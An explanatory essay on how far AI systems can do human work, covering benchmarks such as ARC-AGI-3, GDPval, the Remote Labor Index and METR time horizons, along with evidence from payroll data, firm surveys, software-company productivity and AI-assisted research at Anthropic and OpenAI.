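Astra starts each game without information about the rules or the goal, and by the later levels it uses what it learned in the earlier ones. It does this by keeping a record of the game and reasoning from it, without changing its connections. The most common criticism of these systems, that they can't go on learning after training, is therefore now false in its strongest form.

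It is still unclear whether such learning lasts. A person who plays one of these games on Monday will probably remember on Friday how it works, and may be quicker at a similar one. The ARC-AGI-3 score covers only what happens within each game, so it does not measure whether a system remembers anything afterwards.

Developers have several ways of making up for fixed connections. The simplest is to give the model a long context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once. In *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a model ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家, most of the leading models at the end of November could take in a million tokens. That is about 770,000 words, or what a child who hears ten million words a year would hear in four weeks. When the window is full, the software has to drop or condense some of the text. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long contexts are expensive and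 can overload a model's attention.

Another method is to let the model search documents stored outside it. This works for finding last year's contract but less well for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a hospital ward's routines. Letting some of the model's connections keep changing would imitate human memory more closely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of adjustable connections that training would update as the system gains experience, while the rest of the model stays the same.

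There is little evidence on how much this weakness still matters. GPT-5 scored the zero for memory storage, and companies have released many better models since. By late November OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general scorecard, with 65 points. Neither that index nor the IT之家 ranking, which is based on users' votes for the answers they prefer, shows whether a system will remember next month what a user taught it today.

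The ARC-AGI-3 results are indirect evidence about memory. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves raised its score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, and the same change raised Astra's from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. Poor memory was therefore holding both models back, and better software around the model fixed much of the problem within a single game. Similar software might do the same for a month of office work, but there would be far more to remember, and the system would have to decide what to keep before knowing what it will need. A simple, direct test would be to teach a system the routines of a hospital ward on Monday, start a new conversation, and check on Friday whether it can follow them as well as a new nurse who had the same lesson.

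### Practising for the exam

High scores are less impressive if a model has practised on the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Its testers gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle written as numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours in their instructions. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

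A developer can prepare a model for a test's private questions without seeing them. The model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked, perhaps millions of times. This produces real skill, but only at that kind of puzzle. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions, or using new ones of the same type, to check whether the model still performs well.

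ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this kind of preparation by publishing only 25 of the 135 games and deliberately making the private ones different. They have some evidence that narrow preparation doesn't carry over. The harness that helped Opus 4.6 score 97.1 per cent on one game left it at zero on another that the harness's designers hadn't seen. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI trained Astra on home-made games in the same style. If it did, the practice carried over to 55 unfamiliar games so well that Astra usually needed fewer moves than people, which is much closer to general learning than to memorising answers.

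Benchmarks also stop being difficult for AI systems sooner than they used to. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six. In February 2026, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues noted in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that systems of every type did much worse on each new version. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits on how machines combine the rules they have learned. But by July, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Low scores on a new test are therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit, though they do show how current models perform.

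Because of this history, some people complain that sceptics produce a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one. The complaint is partly fair. Chollet said in the spring that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose very rapidly, and ARC Prize is now planning tests of open-ended invention. But Chollet had not said that such a rise would mean AGI had been achieved, and ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

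ARC Prize also has a principled reason for changing its tests. It wants to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, so it looks for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. Once machines can do a task, it no longer helps to measure that gap. If designers searched hard and found no more such tasks, the sceptics would have lost their best argument. Anyone who announces AGI without defining it can also change the standard, by lowering it.

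Marcus and Brundage wrote down their conditions in advance, which protects against both. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder condition, also fixed in advance. A developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If the developer kept all later writing out of the training text, the system couldn't have copied the answer. But far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail only because it had too little training text. The test also sets a much higher standard than human level, because almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed it.

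## How AI systems do on whole jobs and physical tasks

In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of paid human jobs a machine could do acceptably. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he showed Stanford students a sample of 22 jobs from a public list of more than 1,500. Some, such as paralegal and proofreader, consist mostly of reading and writing. At least eight are mainly physical, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, so a system that did all the others would still fail more than a third of the sample.

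Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his reply: "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

The test suits the question of replacing labour because a machine that passes is already doing the work, whereas a machine that wins a game may or may not be able to hold a job. But the test counts only whole jobs, so it could miss a large loss of employment. Suppose ten clerks each do the same ten tasks, which take equally long, and a machine takes over seven of them. Three clerks could then do the remaining work, even though the machine can't do a clerk's whole job.

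The full test would be a huge undertaking, so researchers have instead tried AI systems on samples of paid work. The results of two of the best-known studies seem to conflict.

### An office task and a freelance project

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a spreadsheet of prices and the relevant international standards.

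Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour. The work sometimes contained clues that a model had produced it, however, and Grok's occasionally included its name. In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with graders preferring its work or calling a tie 47.6 per cent of the time.

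Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on complete projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and ended up with 240 projects worth about $144,000 in total. The projects include animating an advertisement, designing a flat and arranging a song for particular instruments. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

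In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Together those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2 per cent of the total value.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Single tasks, mostly research and writing | Whole projects, mostly design, video, sound and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
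| Success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | A client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score in the original 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score by February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The February figures come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026). GPT-5.2 Pro had the best GDPval score, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September. Other companies' models have scores on a variant called GDPval-AA. For example, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports 1,861 points for Claude Opus 5. But in the version Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares models only with one another, so those points don't measure how a model compares with a professional.

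### Why the scores are so far apart

Length can't be the main reason models do worse on the freelance projects than on GDPval. The projects are longer, and models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But within the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham also reviewed a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, whose designers deliberately made its banking, consulting and corporate law tasks hard for models. The tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30 per cent, far below the best on GDPval.

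The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval mostly calls for text and office documents, which language models are good at. A freelancer making a 3D model of some earbuds has to get dozens of visual details right and see when one is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the agents' failures came from not being able to check and correct their own work. Some of these failures were obvious, such as delivering an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drawing the same house differently from one view to the next. The agents did much better at separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos and writing code for interactive charts.

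Both studies give the AI system instructions and all the files it needs, so it doesn't have to find out what the job is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Both benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well AI systems would do in real jobs. GDPval probably does so more, because a self-contained brief is, Brand and Burnham think, less realistic for an office worker than for a freelancer. APEX-Agents is closer to office work because it adds irrelevant files from other projects.

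The two standards for success also differ. A GDPval win shows only that the grader preferred the model's work to the human's, and both may be poor. Work that loses may still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues showed some of GPT-5's losing work to new experts, who rated nearly half of it acceptable but weaker than the human's, about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic, and the other 23 per cent better than the human's. GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, so small differences in its scores mean little.

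Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94 per cent of the time, perhaps because so much of the AI agents' work in 2025 was plainly unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

### From six projects to fifty-one

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16 per cent by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs, which runs the human grading, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent (51 of the 240 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 per cent (50 projects).

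Some of this progress came from giving the agents more time, better tools and feedback. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, while the 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when necessary, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Better models still account for much of the gain, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same general setup, though it also had a larger budget.

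That budget was up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 had spent the maximum every time, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 per project for a freelancer. The actual cost per success was lower, because the testers set the limit so that most projects would finish before reaching it. A client would also have to recognise the failures, which outnumbered the successes five to one.

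AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed.

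### Ninety times as fast, or 12 per cent faster

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model once, checking the result and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

T is the expected total time, M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, and H is the time a professional needs to do the task alone. The win rate, w, is the share of tasks on which the model's work is better than the professional's.

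A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, while GPT-5 took about 4.5, making it 90 times as fast. But reviewing GPT-5's work took 109 minutes, and that work beat the professional's on only 39 per cent of tasks. If the professional redid the other 61 per cent, the expected time per task was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without GPT-5. The older GPT-4o beat the professional on 12.5 per cent of tasks and would have slowed the professional down.

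If GPT-5 had won every time, the same professional would have worked only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. The formula somewhat understates the model's benefit, because it assumes that people start again after a failure, when they could often correct the model's draft, and it leaves out the time a manager would spend reviewing a human's work. Even so, the professional would gain a lot from a more reliable model that needed less checking, and very little from a faster one.

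### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to models. It records how long the people take and how often each model succeeds, then fits a curve to the results. The curve is equivalent to:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. h is the time a person needs for the task, and the model may finish much sooner.

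A model with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours, and with b equal to 1, would succeed 80 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks, but 95 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes or less. An employer who needs dependable work should therefore give more weight to the 80 per cent horizon than to the 50 per cent horizon, which is longer and usually makes the news. The difference also explains why the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) could say in February that agents reliably completed some half-hour programming tasks, when the best models already had 50 per cent horizons of several hours.

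METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", or two working days, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. If a model passes nearly every task, the testers have little data to show where its success rate drops to half. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but warned that those results weren't robust either.

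A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-day jobs. METR's curve relies on tasks getting harder for a model as they take people longer. That is true of software tasks but not of the freelance projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate horizons for those projects, the curve fitted badly. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

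### Nearly finishing a task

Some tests give credit for completing part of a task. OSWorld 2.0, for example, tests how well agents use a computer's ordinary programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these partial scores on the set of tasks that need no internet connection:

- GPT-6 Astra: 72.6 per cent
- Claude Opus 5: 70.2 per cent
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 65.7 per cent

Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' scores don't show how many tasks they completed, because an agent that fills in nine of ten boxes on every form might score 90 per cent without producing a form that anyone could submit.

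Another benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, reports both partial-credit scores and full passes on 122 long tasks from professional work. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4 per cent with partial credit but fully passed only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. Astra scored 73.1 per cent and passed 42.6 per cent. Partial credit is reasonable evidence of augmentation, because an assistant that does three-quarters of a task can save a colleague plenty of time, but the share of tasks completed matters more for automation.

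Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on an even less certain kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

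Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. Companies have also released stronger models since. But the contrast with software tests is still useful, because a programmer can run a test to see whether code works, whereas a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth doing and what their results justify. These agents could do the programming but didn't produce research that people who knew the subject would accept.

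### Kitchens and roads

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers physical work, so even perfect scores on both would not show whether an AI system could do the job of a restaurant dishwasher or a roofer's helper. Machines have washed dishes for decades, but in most restaurants a person still scrapes the plates, loads the machine and notices when a glass comes out dirty.

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak came up with the idea of testing a robot by having it make coffee in an unfamiliar house. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) reports that in 2007 he predicted nobody would ever build a robot that could do it. The robot would have to find the kitchen, identify the coffee machine, search the cupboards for a clean mug and handle hot water safely. A hotel cleaner does similar tasks all day, and also has to handle wet towels, tangled sheets and guests' belongings.

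Robots have made some progress towards doing a cleaner's job in unfamiliar homes. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence tested a two-armed wheeled robot in houses that were not in its training data. It could put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, but the company said it often made mistakes. To do a cleaner's job, a robot would have to tidy every house at a useful speed, without an engineer nearby. Videos can't show that a robot can do this, since a company can film many attempts and publish only the best. A convincing trial would use houses the company didn't choose, count every attempt and record each time a person took control of the robot.

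Small error rates add up over long physical tasks. A robot that puts away each object correctly 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of putting away 100 objects without a mistake. People make mistakes too, but if they drop a spoon, they usually notice and pick it up. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems struggle to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks, and a household robot needs to do both.

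Driving is further ahead, even though mistakes on the road can kill people. In 2004 the US military held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered less than eight miles of the course, which was about 140 miles long. By 2020 Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, was carrying members of the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel.

Driving is easier to automate than housework partly because a car has few controls, mainly the steering, accelerator and brakes, and the driver doesn't have to handle objects on the road. A cleaner has to handle almost everything with the right force, including sheets that change shape when picked up. Roads also have similar lanes, signs and laws from street to street, and a company can map a city before offering rides there, whereas the contents of kitchen drawers vary from home to home. Engineers can collect driving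 data by fitting cameras to cars that people are driving anyway, but far fewer records exist of how hard people grip objects such as eggs.

Driverless taxis also show how employers can automate a job by changing it. Waymo limits where its cars operate, and remote staff can help when a car encounters a confusing situation. Other workers clean and charge the cars. Factories have long adapted work to robot welders by bringing each part to exactly the same place. A hotel might one day choose bedding and furniture that robots can handle. Robots could then replace some cleaners before they could clean every house as well as a person. Private homes will probably be harder to automate because their owners don't arrange them to suit robots.

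### What employers need besides finished work

Most of these studies give an AI system one set of instructions and judge the result, but workers often have to work out what the instructions should be. A client who requests a "modern" kitchen may really want a cheap one, and a good designer finds this out before drawing anything. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, or teamwork, such as project management. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down.

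An employee also remains responsible after the work is finished. A paralegal who later finds a mistake in a filing is expected to tell someone and help correct it. Someone has to answer for a language model's mistakes too, and a client can't sue the model or take away its licence to practise. The new experts who looked at GPT-5's losing work rated about 3 per cent of it catastrophic, for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If an office sent out 1,000 similar documents without checking them, and half were of the losing kind, about 15 could do serious harm. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't include the cost of such mistakes in their estimates of savings.

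The tests can also underestimate AI. The agents had to guess what clients wanted because they couldn't ask them questions, as the freelancers could. Many of the designers' usual programs don't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents had to use less capable software. A manager who knows a system's weaknesses can also give it only the tasks it does well, instead of a random sample.

Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI systems scored very highly on these benchmarks, they would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. That is plausible while systems still need so much checking, but some people could still lose their jobs. If one experienced designer can brief and check five agents, the studio still needs a designer but may not need the four juniors who used to make the drawings.

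## What AI has replaced where it is in use

To find out what AI has replaced, researchers use surveys of firms, payroll records and the work people produce with AI, because benchmarks cannot show whether, for example, a design studio has stopped hiring juniors.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between 17 and 20 per cent said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A government working paper described by TechInformed put the share at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

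Earlier figures are lower partly because the Bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Poleg, who charts the survey, dates the change to 17 November and warns against reading the jump as pure growth. Even under the old wording, though, the share grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

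Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI over the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. In surveys of individuals, about 41 per cent said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, according to Allen. This figure may be higher because some employees use a chatbot without telling their managers.

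None of these surveys measures replacement. They count a firm as an AI user whether it once had a chatbot tidy up an email or has replaced its call centre with AI.

### Handing over a task or sharing it

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks what people ask Claude to do. Claude reads anonymised transcripts and answers set questions about them, such as how much autonomy the user gave it (Anthropic, 2026). A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the task, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together.

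In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 per cent of business use through its API, which lets companies' own programs call the model, and about half of use on its chat website, Claude.ai. According to Anthropic, augmentation had risen slightly in both by February 2026. The June 2026 report samples conversations more often and groups them differently, so its figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

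Some of the tasks in the 77 per cent are work that nobody would have been paid to do, so machines did not take all of them from people. Augmentation can also reduce the number of jobs, if one translator with Claude does the work of two. The index covers only Claude's users, and Claude itself classifies the tasks.

### Doubling output at a software company

Software development is the best place to look for evidence that AI has replaced human work, because programmers adopted AI early and record every change they make. They usually submit each change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can review before adding it to the product.

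In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

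Some of that increase would have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, a developer might go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown by 50%, but He and colleagues would attribute only a 25% increase to AI, because 30 is 25% more than 24.

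Their preferred model also allows the benefit to grow with practice:

log(y) = a + m + 0.11 + 0.025 × log(1 + C)

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer submits in a month, a is that developer's usual level, and m covers whatever affected the whole company that month. The 0.11 applies once the developer uses AI, and C is the number of lines AI has written for them so far. For a developer with 50,000 AI-written lines, the last two terms add up to 0.38, which multiplies the number of pull requests by e<sup>0.38</sup>, or 1.46. He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate for April 2026.

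The true effect could be smaller. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and his colleagues think those methods attribute too much of the company's growth in early 2026 to the passage of time. Practice is also hard to separate from improvements in the models and from ability, because productive developers accumulate more AI-written lines. When the team tried to measure the effect of each new model, a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to help as much as the real ones.

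The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on developers' spending on it. Their average monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856. The benefit was also concentrated in newer code, and in code from before 2022 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

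The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number per developer grew 2.09-fold. The number of people submitting code must therefore have grown by about half (3.1/2.09 ≈ 1.48), even though AI was writing most of the code.

### Where the extra code went

The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI as well.

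| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Here AI also took over part of the checking, which was supposed to keep people employed once machines could do the rest. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But developers can leave code in place that will be hard to maintain, so this measure could miss slower damage.

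Something similar may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of pull requests showed signs of AI authorship, and people reviewed these less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for how much each contributor submitted, so a few heavy users may account for it.

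AI has also increased the amount of code programmers write by much more than the number of products they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched AI users with similar developers in a sample of more than 100,000 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers had only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases.

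Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. Someone has to decide what to build, for example, and whether it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. Economists' standard formula for two inputs with that elasticity, if both count equally, is:

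Y = [(A<sup>−3</sup> + H<sup>−3</sup>) / 2]<sup>−1/3</sup>

If AI's contribution to finished output rises by 180 per cent and people's contribution stays the same, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by just 26 per cent. These figures assume that the two contributions have equal weight, but the 24 per cent is close to the 30 per cent that Demirer and colleagues observed.

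Customer demand is another limit. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so a new app may mostly take users from an old one.

These comparisons could still mislead. A developer who starts using an agent at the beginning of a busy project will seem to have sped up because of the agent. Counting releases also gives a spelling correction the same weight as a major new feature, so the value of what developers released could have grown by more or less than 30 per cent.

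### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI lets experienced staff do more, employers may need fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, looked for this drop in demand for beginners in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By their August 2026 update, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19 per cent behind that of their peers in less exposed work. They found no widespread displacement across the economy.

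The 19 per cent gap is relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed occupations had stayed there, the exposed ones would be at 81. If the less exposed occupations had grown to 125, the exposed ones could still have grown slightly, to 101.

To isolate AI's effect, such studies rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do and combine the ratings with employment records, as Brookings explains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for other economic shocks. Their best evidence that the occupations weren't simply declining comes from older workers. In customer service, for example, employment among older staff stayed fairly stable or grew while it fell among the young, according to a brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

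But the ratings measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap, according to Fortune. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners most. The timing partly supports this explanation. SIEPR notes that other researchers found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain from 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November that year.

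Remote work is another possible cause. Jobs done entirely at a computer tend to be exposed to AI and are also the easiest to do from home. If managers find it harder to train a beginner they rarely meet, they might prefer experienced staff even without AI. Comparing office jobs with equally exposed jobs done at home would help separate the two causes. Neither remote work nor interest rates easily explains why the gap was still widening in 2026, but AI may have added to a decline that something else began.

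Wu's study found no spike in graduate unemployment, which is reassuring about graduates as a whole but could miss a problem in a few occupations. Suppose a tenth of graduates normally enter jobs exposed to AI, and employers hire 19 per cent fewer of them for those jobs. About 2 per cent of all graduates would then need other work, such as in a café. If half of them found it, graduate unemployment would rise by about one percentage point, which ordinary changes in the economy could hide.

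Interviews with employers also suggest that AI affects hiring more than dismissals. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, for *Working with AI* (November 2026). Only two reported that staff had lost jobs to automation, but about two-thirds said they were hiring less because of AI. Ten said they were hiring more. Another five had dismissed employees who refused to use it. A law firm found that its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote some first drafts, so it had juniors and seniors correct the drafts together. Customers who agree to talk to their supplier aren't a representative sample, and managers may prefer to credit AI for a hiring freeze that has other causes.

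Anthropic's hiring has changed in the same direction. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires. The company hired more technical staff overall, but unless total technical hiring at least tripled, it hired fewer juniors than before.

### AI systems that help to build AI

Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

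Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work had reached AL5, but more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI did at least large parts of a task under close direction.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. A model might overrate Claude's part in a project because staff wrote down what they asked Claude to do but not what they worked out in their heads. If this bias stayed the same from February to August, the rise would be more reliable than the 26 per cent figure. But staff may have begun to record more of their work with Claude, and outsiders can't check this.

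If the 26 per cent of research work that AI leads took no human time and everything else stayed the same, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much, so this alone would not double the speed of research. Supervising the AI would reduce the gain, and its help with the other 74 per cent would increase it.

OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene. Needing help is consistent with the description "intern", but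 the system had not yet replaced the researchers who supervise it.

Automating research tasks should eventually make the models improve faster. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace, but in November 2026, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR reported a marked acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

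The two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR included unreleased models, some of which Anthropic finished training only between July and October, and its interval includes speeds well short of a doubling. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

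METR's evidence is the best available from outside the companies, but its estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so models could improve twice as fast on them without improving at the same rate on messier work.

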